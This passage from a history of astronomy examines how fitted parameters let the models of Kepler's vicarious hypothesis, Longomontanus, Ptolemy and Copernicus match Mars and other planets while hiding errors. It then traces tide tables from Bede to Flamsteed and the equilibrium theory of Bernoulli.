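When Kepler arrived in Prague, another of Tycho's assistants, Christian Longomontanus, was already working on Mars. Richard Kremer reconstructs Longomontanus's theory in a chapter of Juste, van Dalen and colleagues (2020), *Ptolemy's Science of the Stars in the Middle Ages*. Tycho and Longomontanus believed that the theory matched Mars's longitudes at opposition to within 2 minutes, but the errors reached 9 minutes in the figures that Kepler later printed. Away from opposition, the errors in longitude reached 1½°, and the theory also failed to predict Mars's latitudes. Tycho moved Longomontanus to the Moon and gave Mars to Kepler.

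Kepler started from twelve oppositions of Mars, ten from Tycho's records and two he observed himself. At opposition the Earth lies between the Sun and Mars, so Mars has the same longitude from the Earth as from the Sun, and the distances do not matter. Astronomers had always defined opposition by the mean Sun, which is an empty point. Kepler used the true Sun because he thought only a real body could move a planet.

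Kepler gave Mars a circular orbit with an equant, as Ptolemy might have done, but he did not assume that the circle's centre lay halfway between the Sun and the equant. This left four unknowns: the direction of the line through the Sun, centre and equant, the position of the centre on that line, the position of the equant, and the time when Mars was farthest from the Sun. Four oppositions were enough to determine them. Kepler knew no direct way to solve the problem, so he guessed, calculated and corrected the guess, and needed 70 trials. Taking the circle's radius as 1, he found that the Sun was 0.11332 from the centre and the equant was 0.07232 from it on the other side.

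He then calculated the other eight oppositions, which served as held-out data. According to Tufts University, the average error was about 50 seconds of arc and the greatest was 2 minutes 12 seconds. Tycho's observations were uncertain by about 2 minutes, so the model was as accurate as the data could show. It predicted the oppositions this well even though Mars does not move on a circle and its motion is not uniform about any fixed point. Kepler called it his *hypothesis vicaria*, or substitute hypothesis, and English writers usually call it the vicarious hypothesis.

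### How a fitted parameter hid the error

The series for the equant in the account of Ptolemy's model explains the success. There, the Sun and the equant were both at a distance *e* from the centre. Now let the Sun be at a distance *a* and the equant at a distance *b*. The same triangle gives

tan(*T* − *M*) = (*a* + *b*) sin *M* / (√(1 − *b*² sin² *M*) − *a* cos *M*),

where *M* is again the mean anomaly and *T* the true anomaly. For small *a* and *b* this becomes

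*T* ≈ *M* + (*a* + *b*) sin *M* + ½*a*(*a* + *b*) sin 2*M*.

Kepler's laws require

*T* ≈ *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*.

The first corrections agree if *a* + *b* = 2*e*. The second corrections then agree if *ae* = (5/4)*e*², so *a* = (5/4)*e* and *b* = (3/4)*e*. This is the 5:3 split mentioned earlier, and it removes the whole second-order error. After a slight adjustment of *a* + *b*, the third-order terms leave an error of only about 0.6 minutes of arc for Mars.

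Kepler had no such series, but his trials brought him close to this split. A 5:3 split of his total, 0.18564, would give 0.1160 and 0.0696. His own values are in the ratio 4.7:3, and the difference adds less than an arcminute of error. Tycho and Longomontanus had arrived at exactly 5:3 before him. Kremer does not know how they found it. He cites a modern analysis by Yasukatsu Maeyama in which the same ratio gives the best match to the ellipse.

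The series also shows why Kepler's fit could be so wrong about the centre's position. The large first correction depends only on *a* + *b*, the distance from the Sun to the equant. The centre's position affects only the small second correction. Moving the centre by 0.0205, from where Kepler put it to the halfway point, changes the longitudes by at most 6.5 minutes, while moving the equant by the same amount changes them by up to 70 minutes. The longitudes therefore constrain the equant's distance from the Sun much more tightly than the centre's position, so the centre could shift to compensate for an error elsewhere in the model.

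Kepler had described this in his defence of Tycho. The misplaced centre and the uniform motion around the equant are both errors, but together they give the right longitude. In the *Astronomia Nova*, his book on Mars, he devoted a chapter to why and how far a false hypothesis can yield the truth, and explained that the longitudes depend more on the equant's position than on the centre's.

### Latitudes and the eight minutes

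The vicarious hypothesis gave good longitudes but wrong distances. In it, Mars's distance from the Sun varies by 11.3% either side of its average, while the true figure is 9.3%. It puts Mars at 1.696 times the Earth's distance from the Sun at its farthest, instead of 1.665, and at 1.351 times at its nearest, instead of 1.382. These errors are only about 2%, and they cannot be detected from longitudes at opposition.

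The orbit of Mars is tilted by 1°50′ to the plane of the Earth's orbit, and Kepler could measure this tilt from the planet's latitude without knowing any distances. He chose times when the Earth was on the line where the two planes cross and Mars appeared at right angles to that line. The line of sight then lies in the plane of Mars's orbit, so the planet's latitude equals the tilt.

With the tilt known, the latitude of Mars at opposition depends on its distance. The closer Mars is to the Earth, the farther from the ecliptic it appears. Suppose that Mars is at opposition, nearest the Sun and as far as possible from the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Earth's orbit is simplified to a circle, Mars would appear 6°37′ from the ecliptic at its true distance and 7°2′ at the distance given by the vicarious hypothesis, a difference of 25 minutes. When Mars is farthest from the Sun, the difference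 is about 7 minutes in the other direction. Tycho's observations were easily accurate enough to show both differences.

Kepler concluded from the latitudes that the Sun's distance from the centre must be between 0.080 and 0.099, well below the 0.113 of his fit. He also checked it using triangles between the Earth, the Sun and Mars. He knew the Earth's distance from the Sun and could find the angles from Tycho's observations, Tycho's theory of the Sun and the vicarious hypothesis itself. The resulting distances also put the centre near the halfway point.

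Kepler therefore tried putting the center of Mars's orbit exactly halfway between the Sun and the equant point. This removed the errors in latitude but brought back the second-order error of Ptolemy's equant, and he found longitudes wrong by up to 8 arcminutes.

| Distance from Sun to centre | Longitudes at opposition | Latitudes and distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.113, from the fit | right to about 2′ | wrong |
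| 0.093, halfway to the equant | wrong by up to 8′ | right |

No single position of the centre served for both columns. Kepler concluded that the circle was wrong, or the equant, or both.

Earlier astronomers would have accepted an error of 8 arcminutes. Tufts University puts the old observational standard at 10 arcminutes. Kepler wrote that Ptolemy could have ignored such an error, but that nobody who had Tycho's observations could. The error was four times the uncertainty in Tycho's observations, and Kepler could tell from it that the model was false only because he knew how accurate those observations were.

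Kepler kept using the vicarious hypothesis because it gave the direction of Mars from the Sun at any date to within about 2 arcminutes. He used those directions in the calculations that led him to the ellipse. He had found out that the model was accurate for directions, and why, so he could rely on it for those alone.

### Longomontanus keeps the circles

Longomontanus later became professor of mathematics in Copenhagen, and in 1622 he published a complete astronomy, the *Astronomia Danica*. He had read the *Astronomia Nova* and adopted most of Kepler's oppositions and his use of the true Sun, but he rejected the ellipse because he held that all celestial motion must be circular or composed of circles. His work shows how well the old components could fit the best data of the time.

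For Mars he used two small epicycles on a circle around the Sun, with radii 0.1484 and 0.0371 times that of the circle. Together they produce nearly the same motion as Kepler's off-centre circle and equant. They reproduce the longitudes at opposition to within 3 arcminutes, but like Kepler's model they make Mars's distance from the Sun vary too much. It varies by 0.1484 − 0.0371 = 0.1113 either side of its average, when it should vary by 0.093.

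Longomontanus dealt with the consequences in a way that Kremer has found in no other astronomer. He made the distance between the Earth and the Sun depend on where Mars was. In units of the radius of Mars's large circle, its average value is 0.66788 when Mars is at its farthest from the Sun and 0.64202 when Mars is at its nearest. Nothing about Mars could really change the Earth's distance from the Sun to this extent. But the direction in which Mars appears from the Earth depends only on the ratio of the two distances, and the ratios come out right:

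- With Mars at its farthest, 0.66788/1.1113 = 0.601. The true ratio is 1/1.665 = 0.601.
- With Mars at its nearest, 0.64202/0.8887 = 0.722. The true ratio is 1/1.382 = 0.724.

Longomontanus had set these values from four observations of Mars near the two ends of its orbit. One fitted parameter had hidden the error in the longitudes at opposition by making the distances wrong, and a second now hid the error in the distances. Kepler had described in 1596 how the defender of a false hypothesis can escape refutation this way, by continuing to add false assumptions.

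The results were more accurate than those of older tables, which could be wrong by up to 5° when Mars was close to the Earth. In the comparison with modern positions in Juste and colleagues, Longomontanus's errors at opposition are about as small as those of Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627 (2 or 3 minutes). Before and after opposition, Longomontanus's errors rise to about 30 minutes, while Kepler's stay near 3. Kremer leaves open how much of the difference comes from the circles and how much from poorly chosen values, such as the direction of the orbit's long axis.

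Models built on circles might have predicted Mars's position more accurately than they did. Kepler measured Mars's motion from the true Sun and gave the Earth's orbit an equant, with the orbit's centre halfway between the equant and the Sun. Neither change required an ellipse. Tufts University reports that these two changes alone cut the errors for Mars from more than 4° to a few arcminutes, and that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have adopted both by giving the epicycle an equant.

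Longomontanus said he would give up circles when combinations of them could no longer represent the phenomena, and he added that such combinations can trace nearly any curve. As Hanson's argument about epicycles shows, that makes the condition almost impossible to meet, because an astronomer can always add another circle when the model doesn't fit.

Longomontanus also avoided the test that had shown the vicarious hypothesis to be false. Kepler required one theory of Mars to give both longitudes and latitudes. Longomontanus, like Ptolemy and Copernicus, had a separate theory for each, so a mistake in the distances that made the latitudes wrong did not count against his theory of longitude.

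Many users saw nothing wrong with this. Lorenz Eichstad, a physician in Stettin who published astrological calendars, compared tables by Longomontanus, Kepler and a follower of Copernicus for the winter solstice of 1629. Some of the planetary positions differed by more than a degree. He chose the tables by Longomontanus, who had spent ten years observing with Tycho. His comparison did not mention ellipses or which bodies orbit which. Osiander's second premise was enough for Eichstad, who needed longitudes for horoscopes.

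### When there is no second quantity to observe

Kepler's test worked on Mars because its latitudes could be observed and depended on the distances, which the vicarious hypothesis had wrong. More longitudes at opposition would not have revealed the error, because the model would have predicted them as well as it had the eight already tested. If the orbit of Mars had no tilt, its latitude would always be zero, and Kepler would have had only the triangles to test the distances.

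Astronomers often could not measure the quantity that would have decided between rival systems. In his defence of Tycho, Kepler named the parallax of Mars as evidence that could distinguish systems that agreed about longitudes. Parallax is the small shift in a body's apparent position when an observer on Earth views it from a different place, and it is larger for nearer bodies. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Mars is always farther away than the Sun. In the arrangements of Copernicus and Tycho, Mars can come as close as 0.4 of the Sun's distance, where its parallax would be more than twice the Sun's. But the parallax of Mars never exceeds about 24 seconds of arc, a fifth of the uncertainty in Tycho's observations. Ptolemy's false arrangement therefore had a false consequence that nobody in 1600 could observe.

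Even a perfect measurement of that parallax would not have distinguished Tycho's system from Copernicus's, because the two have the same distances between the Sun, the Earth and the planets and differ only in whether the Earth or the Sun is at rest. Kepler therefore turned to the "physical corollary" and asked what could make the planets move. He argued that the Sun drives them by a force like magnetism, and he admitted that much of this physics was conjecture. He was right that the planets go round the Sun, but magnetism does not drive them, and he had no independent measurement of the force that could have revealed the error.

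## How Ptolemy's model failed and why it was replaced

Ptolemy's model failed in four ways, not all of which came from its assumption that the Earth stands still. Small errors in its rates of motion caused errors in predicted positions that grew over the centuries. It implied changes in the Moon's apparent width that anyone could see did not happen. In 1610, telescope observations showed phases of Venus that were impossible in Ptolemy's arrangement. Nobody could extend the model to comets or use it to explain what makes planets move.

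### Rates that drifted

Over time, a wrong rate of motion harms predictions more than a wrong eccentricity. Ptolemy took his theory of the Sun from Hipparchus, a Greek astronomer of the second century BC. His eccentricity for the Sun was 25% larger than the modern value, according to *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015), but the resulting error in the Sun's position repeats every year without growing. *The Ptolemaic universe* puts the greatest error in Hipparchus's solar longitudes at about 22 minutes of arc. The theory's length for the year was wrong by only 6½ minutes of time, or one part in 80,000, but this error accumulates. After 1,000 years it amounts to four and a half days, in which the Sun moves nearly 4½°.

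Ptolemy's figure for precession was also wrong. The equinox, from which astronomers measure longitude, shifts against the stars, so the longitude of every star grows by 1° in about 72 years. Ptolemy used 1° in 100 years, so his star longitudes are nearly 4° too small after 1,000 years. Measured against the stars, his predicted position for the Sun falls behind the true one by only about half a degree in that time, because the two errors mostly cancel.

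When astronomers measured precession again about a thousand years later, they got a faster rate than Ptolemy's. Many concluded that the rate varied, and they added a variable correction called trepidation to their tables. The variation does not exist, and they inferred it because Ptolemy's rate was wrong. Gingerich (2020), in *Gallucci's pseudo Copernican equatorium, Venice, 1593*, notes that the corrected rate was also failing by Copernicus's time.

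Historians can use drift to estimate when a table was fitted. *A study of ancient Khmer ephemerides* (2017) compares positions calculated by old Cambodian methods with modern values. For most bodies, the errors are smallest around AD 500 and larger before and after. The pattern closely resembles that of Indian tables from about the same date, which suggests the methods came from India.

Tables based on a moving Earth drift in the same way if their rates are wrong, so drift is not evidence about whether the Earth moves. Astronomers can correct either kind of table by observing again and resetting the numbers.

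### The width of the Moon

Ptolemy's theory of the Moon gave fairly good longitudes but very poor distances. The Moon can be up to 5° ahead of or behind its average position at new and full moon, and up to about 7.7° at half moon. Hipparchus had fitted his theory to eclipses, which occur only at new and full moon, so it did not account for the larger deviation at half moon. Ptolemy reproduced this deviation by bringing the epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon, which makes the epicycle look bigger.

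In Ptolemy's units, the Moon's epicycle has a radius of 5.25, and its centre is 60 from the Earth at new and full moon but only 39.4 at half moon. The Moon's greatest distance is 60 + 5.25 = 65.25 and its least is 39.4 − 5.25 = 34.1, a ratio of 1.9. Carman reports the greatest distance as 64;10 (64 and 10/60) Earth radii, and the least is about 33½. A Moon half a degree wide at its farthest would be nearly a degree wide at its nearest, but the real Moon's apparent width varies by only about 14%.

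The error was much smaller for eclipse prediction, the theory's main use. At new and full moon, the distance ranges only from 54.75 to 65.25, a ratio of 1.19, so eclipse predictions suffered little. At half moon, the error could affect the Moon's predicted position as well as its width. An observer who sees the Moon on the horizon sees it about 1° lower than it would appear from the Earth's centre. If the Moon were 33½ Earth radii away, the shift would be 1.7°.

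Ptolemy used his lunar theory for more than calculating positions. In the *Planetary Hypotheses*, he took the Moon's distances from it as the first step in working out the size of the universe, placing Mercury's nearest point just beyond the Moon's farthest. Gingerich counts the Moon's changing apparent size and the rate of precession as the system's two major errors.

Putting the Earth at the centre cannot have caused this failure, because the Moon does orbit the Earth. Ibn al-Shatir in fourteenth-century Damascus, and later Copernicus, replaced Ptolemy's mechanism with a second small epicycle. This kept the predicted longitudes nearly the same and reduced the ratio of the Moon's greatest distance to its least to about 1.3.

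### Venus through a telescope

A planet's longitudes fix the proportions of its circles but not their scale. If Venus's deferent and epicycle are both doubled in size, the planet still appears in the same direction at every moment. Ptolemy chose the scale by fitting the planets' spheres inside one another. This put Venus between 166 and 1,079 Earth radii away, with the Sun always beyond it at 1,160 or more.

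That choice determines how much of Venus's disc can appear lit. In Ptolemy's model, the centre of Venus's epicycle always lies roughly in the Sun's direction. If the whole epicycle is nearer than the Sun, the planet's sunlit side mostly faces away from the Earth, so its disc always appears less than half lit. At Ptolemy's distances, at most about 35% of the disc appears lit. If the whole epicycle lay beyond the Sun, the disc would always appear more than half lit.

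Galileo watched Venus through a telescope in the last months of 1610. It appeared at first small and nearly round, then as a half disc, and then as a large crescent. Venus must therefore pass both behind the Sun and in front of it. Better measurements of its longitude could not have shown this, because enlarging or shrinking all the circles in Ptolemy's model of Venus by the same factor leaves the predicted longitudes unchanged.

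The phases of Venus ruled out where Ptolemy had placed the planet, but did not show that the Earth moves. *The Copernican Episode* quotes Mark Graubard as saying that they "disproved Ptolemy, but not Brahe". In Tycho Brahe's system, Venus circles the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Ptolemy's model gives the same arrangement if its circles for Venus are enlarged until the centre of the epicycle coincides with the Sun.

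### Comets and causes

Ptolemy fitted his circles to each planet separately, using periods that astronomers had established over centuries. He could not have done the same for a comet visible for only a few weeks, nor worked out its circles from those of Mars. This limitation became serious when Tycho found that the comet of 1577 had too little parallax to be nearer than the Moon, which meant it was moving through the region that Ptolemy had filled with solid spheres.

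Newton's law of gravitation applies to both comets and planets, so astronomers could work out a comet's path from a few weeks of observations. Edmond Halley used the law to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. The comet passed closest to the Sun in March 1759.

Ptolemy's geometry also did not explain what causes the planets' motions. The equant is an empty point, and nothing in the model implies that Jupiter disturbs Saturn, as it does. Copernicus's system of 1543 too consisted of circles that astronomers had to fit planet by planet, and it included no force. These shortcomings therefore gave nobody in the sixteenth century a reason to prefer Copernicus, though they eventually counted in favour of Newton's theory.

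### Tycho's comparisons

In his notebooks, Tycho often recorded the predictions of the rival systems next to his observations. Inference collects these comparisons, which run from 1564 to 1601. "Ptolemy" here means the Alfonsine Tables, and "Copernicus" means the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold, a professor at Wittenberg, calculated from Copernicus's book and published in 1551. Copernicus was closer to Tycho's observations in 172 of 301 longitude comparisons and Ptolemy in 122, with seven ties. The table shows how often each was closer, excluding ties.

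| Body | Longitude: Copernicus | Longitude: Ptolemy | Latitude: Copernicus | Latitude: Ptolemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 15 | 54 | – | – |
| Moon | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Mercury | 20 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| Venus | 11 | 19 | 6 | 20 |
| Mars | 51 | 7 | 17 | 38 |
| Jupiter | 35 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Saturn | 30 | 16 | 17 | 22 |

Whether Ptolemy's or Copernicus's model was more accurate depended on the body and on whether longitude or latitude was being compared. Copernicus's model was more accurate in 51 of the 59 longitude comparisons for Mars, while Ptolemy's was more accurate in 54 of the 73 for the Sun. Ptolemy's was also more accurate in 84 of the 132 latitude comparisons for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

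The Alfonsine Tables and the Prutenic Tables could both be badly wrong. In August 1593, their predictions for Mars were off by about 5° and 4° respectively. According to Gingerich, this failure recurred for a few weeks every 32 years, and apparently nobody had noticed it for centuries.

There is less evidence than the counts suggest, because the observations come in clusters. Of the 59 comparisons for Mars, 31 date from 1591 and 1593, and one night's error is usually close to that of the night before. For Venus, Ptolemy did better in all nine comparisons from 1589 and Copernicus in all eight from 1591, which is more like two results than 17. If each year is counted as a single result, Copernicus did better in 13 of 15 years for Mars and 11 of 13 for Saturn, while Ptolemy did better in six of seven for the Sun, with one year tied. The clustering therefore does not explain Copernicus's lead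 for Mars and Saturn.

The number of wins also doesn't show how large they were. Fifteen of Ptolemy's 16 wins for Saturn come from 1600, all by 5 minutes of arc or less, while the median margin of Copernicus's wins for Saturn was 2°1′. On 23 August 1593, Copernicus won for Mars even though his error was more than 4½°. Accuracy could also depend on who did the calculation. For a lunar eclipse in November 1584, one prediction from the Prutenic Tables was two minutes late. Another, attributed to Michael Maestlin, who had edited a new edition of the same tables, was more than an hour and a half late.

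The effect of the theories is harder to separate from the effect of the tables' age. Gingerich (1975) recalculated the Alfonsine Tables in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* and found that almost all their planetary parameters were Ptolemy's. Copernicus also relied on Ptolemy's observations, but he checked them against recent ones where he could. He found that the apogees of the outer planets had moved in a way that precession did not account for, and he corrected for this movement. A Ptolemaic astronomer could have made the same correction.

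The Alfonsine tables' error for Saturn probably came from a wrong number for the deferent, such as its rate or the direction of its apogee. Between late October and late December 1591, the error stayed between 2°51′ and 2°58′, apart from one entry that is probably a slip. Saturn moved nearly 60° round its epicycle in those two months, and an error in the epicycle would normally have changed over that time.

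The comparisons for the Sun and Moon cannot show whether the Earth moves, because the Sun's longitude is the same whichever of the two is moving, and both systems have the Moon circling the Earth. Without these two bodies, 210 comparisons of longitude remain. Copernicus's model was more accurate in 147 of them and Ptolemy's in 60, but even this lead may be due more to newer parameters than to a better arrangement.

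The failure of August 1593 was different because it came from a structure that both systems shared. Neither gave the Earth's orbit the equant that Kepler later added. Gingerich doubts that anyone could have corrected the Alfonsine error by changing simple parameters without creating errors at another date.

### Did accuracy decide the matter?

In 1957 the historian Thomas Kuhn called Reinhold's new tables "measurably superior" for most purposes. He later changed his mind, writing in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, though he also held that Ptolemaic astronomy was in crisis by the early sixteenth century.

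Gingerich looked for evidence of the crisis and found none. He calculated where the planets had actually been and graphed the errors of two leading almanacs, one based on the old tables and one on Copernicus's parameters. The errors were about the same size. For Mars, they sometimes reached 5° in the older almanacs, and tables based on Copernicus were still wrong by nearly 5° in 1625.

Inference argues that Tycho's comparisons refute this view and that astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt Copernicus's theory. But the two findings are compatible, because one set of tables can be more accurate on most nights even if its largest errors are as big as the other's. Kuhn's later statement is too strong for the longitudes of the outer planets, where Copernicus usually did better. Some astronomers noticed this at the time. In about 1569, Cyprian von Leowitz told Tycho that Copernicus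 agreed better with observations of the outer planets and Ptolemy with those of the inner ones.

Kuhn and Gingerich have better support for their claim that accuracy did little to settle whether the Earth moves. Many astronomers used the new numbers without accepting that the Earth moves. Reinhold is an example. Tredwell and Barker explain that historians once wrongly took his use of Copernicus's models as support for a moving Earth. Tycho, who recorded all these comparisons, also held that the Earth was stationary.

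### Fixed distances and fewer parameters

In his preface, Copernicus complained mainly that his predecessors had failed to find "the fixed symmetry" of the universe's parts. He compared their work to a monster put together from the limbs of different bodies. In Ptolemy's system, astronomers can resize one planet's circles without changing those of the others. In Copernicus's system, the Earth's orbit affects how every planet appears to move, so it provides one scale for them all.

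Gingerich calls this a profound simplification, although by his count Copernicus needed 18 circles for the longitudes and Ptolemy only 15. Kuhn also thought that such harmony attracted Copernicus, but *Was there a crisis before the Copernican revolution* notes that the two historians differ over how important this aesthetic motive was.

The philosopher Malcolm Forster thinks the harmony was evidence and not only a matter of taste. He points out in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* (2006) that each planet provides a separate measurement of how the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other, and that these measurements agree, though they might not have. If the line from the centre of Mars's epicycle to the planet had turned once in 400 days instead of once a year, Ptolemy could have fitted that just as easily, but Copernicus could not have explained it by the Earth's motion.

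Forster and Elliott Sober had made a more general argument for simple theories in 1994. A model with many adjustable parameters fits its own data well partly because it also fits the accidental errors in them, and those errors will be different next time. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, one can correct for this with a simple formula:

estimated predictive accuracy = ln *L* − *k*.

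Here *L* is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the data, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1. Suppose the observations have a typical error of 2 minutes of arc, like Tycho's. An extra epicycle that may turn at any speed adds three parameters (its radius, period and starting position), so to be worth adding it would have to reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 2 × 3 × 2² = 24 square minutes. If two theories fit the old data equally well, the one with fewer adjustable parameters should predict new data better.

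This argument does little to support Copernicus's system, because it did not have fewer parameters than Ptolemy's. Gingerich says that the two systems generally use the same number. Ptolemy needed the ratio of epicycle to deferent for each of five planets, and Copernicus needed the ratio of each planet's orbit to the Earth's. Ptolemy had already linked every planet's motion to the Sun's, and Copernicus explained that link without reducing *k*.

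I. A. Kieseppä raised another objection in 1997, that nobody has proved that Akaike's conditions hold for models built from epicycles. Forster accepts this and proposes cross-validation instead, which leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest and checks how well the model predicts the missing one. He adds that such a score still doesn't measure the agreement between different planets, which was the best evidence Copernicus had. The argument from simplicity works better for Kepler, whose ellipses need fewer parameters than many stacked epicycles.

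Tycho's system has the same agreement between planets, since it keeps the circles of Copernicus and only changes which body is at rest. Later physics contradicted it. Under Newton's law, the Sun and the Earth both move around their common centre of mass, and the much lighter Earth does nearly all the moving. In 1728 James Bradley found that the stars appear to shift by up to 20 seconds of arc either way over the year because the Earth is moving.

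### The Rudolphine Tables and the transit of Mercury

Kepler's Rudolphine Tables of 1627, which combined his laws of planetary motion with Tycho's observations, were much more accurate than either older set. Their errors for Mars around opposition were about 3 arcminutes, roughly a hundredth of the worst errors in older tables. *A Kepler's note on secular inequalities* (2014) describes the agreement between the tables and Tycho's data as excellent. Kepler also compared his calculations with older observations, most of them from the fifteenth century and some from Ptolemy. A comparison over so long a period can reveal drift that is too slow to detect in one observer's lifetime.

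Using the tables, Kepler announced that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and Venus a month later. Nobody had ever reliably observed such a transit, in which the planet appears as a small black spot on the Sun's disc, about 32 arcminutes wide. Mercury moves about 2.4° a day relative to the Sun during a November transit, so the transit lasts at most about five and a half hours. In November 1586 Tycho had found the Alfonsine position of Mercury wrong by almost 4°, an error that would put a predicted transit more than a day and a half from its true time. Kepler had earlier calculated that a transit would occur at the end of May 1607, but he was wrong, and the spot he saw on the Sun then was a sunspot.

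Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and astronomer, saw Mercury cross the Sun on the day Kepler had predicted, though the spot was so small that he had trouble recognising it. *The Reception of the Copernican Revolution Among Provençal Humanists* (2017) calls this the first transit that anyone had predicted and carefully observed, and credits it with strengthening the authority of Kepler's tables. The test was demanding because Mercury was the planet for which Ptolemy's circles had worked worst. But a version of Tycho's system with the same ellipses would have predicted the same transit, so the observation supported Kepler's orbits without showing that the Earth moves. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) reports that it also allowed astronomers to correct Kepler's data for Mercury, which they could do without giving up the ellipse.

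## Tide tables made without a true theory of tides

Sailors could predict tides long before anyone knew what causes them. On most Atlantic coasts the sea rises and falls twice a day. High water and the Moon's passage across the meridian (the north–south line through the point overhead) both come about 50 minutes later each day. The sea rises and falls most just after new and full Moon (spring tides) and least just after the quarters (neap tides). Anyone who knew how long high water lagged behind the Moon at a port could make a tide table for it from the Moon's position alone.

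### Reckoning from the Moon

The monk Bede, writing at Jarrow in northern England in 725, noticed that the sea rises 684 times in twelve lunar months, not the 708 times that exactly two high waters a day would give. *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) cites this as evidence that Bede linked the tide to the Moon. Twelve lunar months last 354 days, in which the Moon crosses the meridian 342 times, and each passage brings two high waters. According to *A Study in the Development of Primitive and Modern Tide Tables* (Hughes, 2005), Bede also counted 57 lunar passages in 59 days. That makes the time between passages 24 × 59/57 hours, or 24 hours 50.5 minutes, which is correct to within five seconds. Bede also knew that the lag between the Moon's passage and high water differs from place to place.

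A manuscript from St Albans Abbey applies such a lag to London Bridge. Lubbock printed its table in *On the Tides* (1837). The table starts at 3 h 48 min for a Moon one day old and adds 48 minutes for each further day, which makes exactly 24 hours over thirty days. Lubbock and Woodworth take the first line as the day of new Moon, when the Moon crosses the meridian at about noon, so the lag would be 3 h 48 min. If the scribe instead counted completed days, the lag at new Moon was three hours, as in seventeenth-century London almanacs.

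Historians have long dated the table to the thirteenth century, but Hughes thinks it is later. He also infers that its author calculated the times rather than observed them, because they advance in even steps. *The Revolution in Tidal Science* (2006) argues that early London times of this kind mark the end of the incoming stream, which comes after the highest water.

The seventeenth-century almanacs used the same rule, three hours plus 48 minutes for each day of the Moon's age. Henry Philips, a writer on navigation, found that it failed between new and full Moon. In *A Letter Written to Dr. John Wallis by Mr. Henry Philips* (1668), he reported that high water at London followed the Moon's passage an hour and a half sooner at the quarters than at new and full Moon. To find the correction for other days, he drew a circle, marked twelve hours around it and divided its diameter into 90 minutes.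 A perpendicular dropped from the hour of the Moon's passage cuts the diameter at the number of minutes to subtract. In modern notation, if the Moon crosses the meridian at *s* o'clock,

correction = 45 × (1 − cos 30°*s*) minutes.

In 1682, John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, and his helpers timed more than 80 high waters on the Thames. He used these observations to improve Philips's correction, changing its size and the phases at which it was greatest and least. Flamsteed's *A Correct Tide-Table* (1683) reports that the new numbers matched over 60 of the observations to within a quarter of an hour. He published tables for 1683 to 1688. The *Directions for the Use of the Following Tide Table*, printed with the 1684 table, gave a fixed time to add or subtract for each of several dozen other ports.

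On 14 January 1684, by the calendar then used in England, the Moon was at first quarter. If it counts as seven days old, it crossed the meridian at 7 × 48 minutes past noon, or 5.36 pm. The three methods then give these times for the evening high water at London Bridge:

| Method | Calculation | High water |
|---|---|---|
| St Albans and the almanacs | 5 h 36 min + 3 h | 8.36 pm |
| Philips | the same, less 89 min | 7.07 pm |
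| Flamsteed | printed table | 6.59 pm |

The daily delay in high water varies widely in Flamsteed's table. Morning high water is 71 minutes later on 3 January than on the 2nd, but only 30 minutes later on the 10th than on the 9th. Seamen had noticed this variation and blamed the wind. Flamsteed replied that a cause as changeable as the wind was unlikely to have such a regular effect.

### Explanations that the tables did not need

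People proposed many theories about what causes the tides. Bede thought the Moon blew on the water. The thirteenth-century scholar Zakariya al-Qazwini suggested the Sun and Moon heat the sea and make it expand, and Leonardo da Vinci compared the tide to breathing. Kepler proposed in 1609 that the Moon attracts the sea, which was close to the truth, but Galileo dismissed the idea as mysticism. As late as 1692, a London journal listed ten competing explanations.

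Replacing one of these theories with another would not have changed any of the times in the tables. Philips had found his correction by watching the river, and he told John Wallis, an Oxford mathematician with a tidal theory of his own, that his paper had "little or no relation to your more curious Philosophical Experiments".

Galileo wanted to use the tides to prove that the Earth moves. He argued that every sea has two motions, from the Earth's yearly orbit and its daily rotation. The two add up on the night side of the Earth and oppose each other on the day side. He concluded that each sea basin speeds up and slows down once a day, making its water slosh back and forth like water in a barge that changes speed. The argument confuses speeds measured relative to the Sun with motion relative to the Earth.

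By itself, this cause would produce one high water a day, always at the same hour. Real high waters are about 12 hours 25 minutes apart, so over time they fall at every hour of the day. A prediction fixed to one hour would miss the nearest high water by up to 6 hours 12 minutes, and by about 3 hours 6 minutes on average, and would leave out the day's other high water. The almanac rule was often two hours wrong near the Moon's quarters, but it was nearly right at new and full Moon and gave a time for every tide. Galileo added that water, once disturbed, keeps swinging at its own rate. This allowed for other intervals, but his theory still did not link the tides to the Moon.

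In 1644 René Descartes proposed that a whirlpool of invisible matter surrounds the Earth and carries the Moon, and that the Moon's presence pushes the whirlpool slightly off centre. This explained the two tides in each lunar day, but it put low water under the Moon, where Newton's theory would later put high water. Observers already had to measure each port's own lag between the Moon's passage and high water, and a lag fitted to the port can hide this difference of about six hours. Jacques Cassini took the tides recorded at Brest between 1711 and 1716 as support for Descartes.

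### Bernoulli's ocean in balance

In 1687 Newton explained why there are two tides a day. The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side. These differences stretch the ocean along the line to the Moon, making a bulge on each side of the Earth, and the Earth's rotation carries each port past both bulges. The Sun has the same effect, but it is weaker.

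In 1740 the Paris Academy of Sciences divided a prize for essays on the tides among four authors, one of whom still defended whirlpools. Another, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, turned Newton's explanation into a method of calculation, using the equilibrium theory. If the sea is always in balance with the pull of Moon and Sun, its height above the average level is

*L*(cos² *μ* − 1/3) + *S*(cos² *σ* − 1/3),

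where *μ* is the Moon's angle from the vertical and *σ* is the Sun's. *L* and *S* are the sizes of the lunar and solar tides. Modern masses and distances make them about 54 cm and 25 cm.

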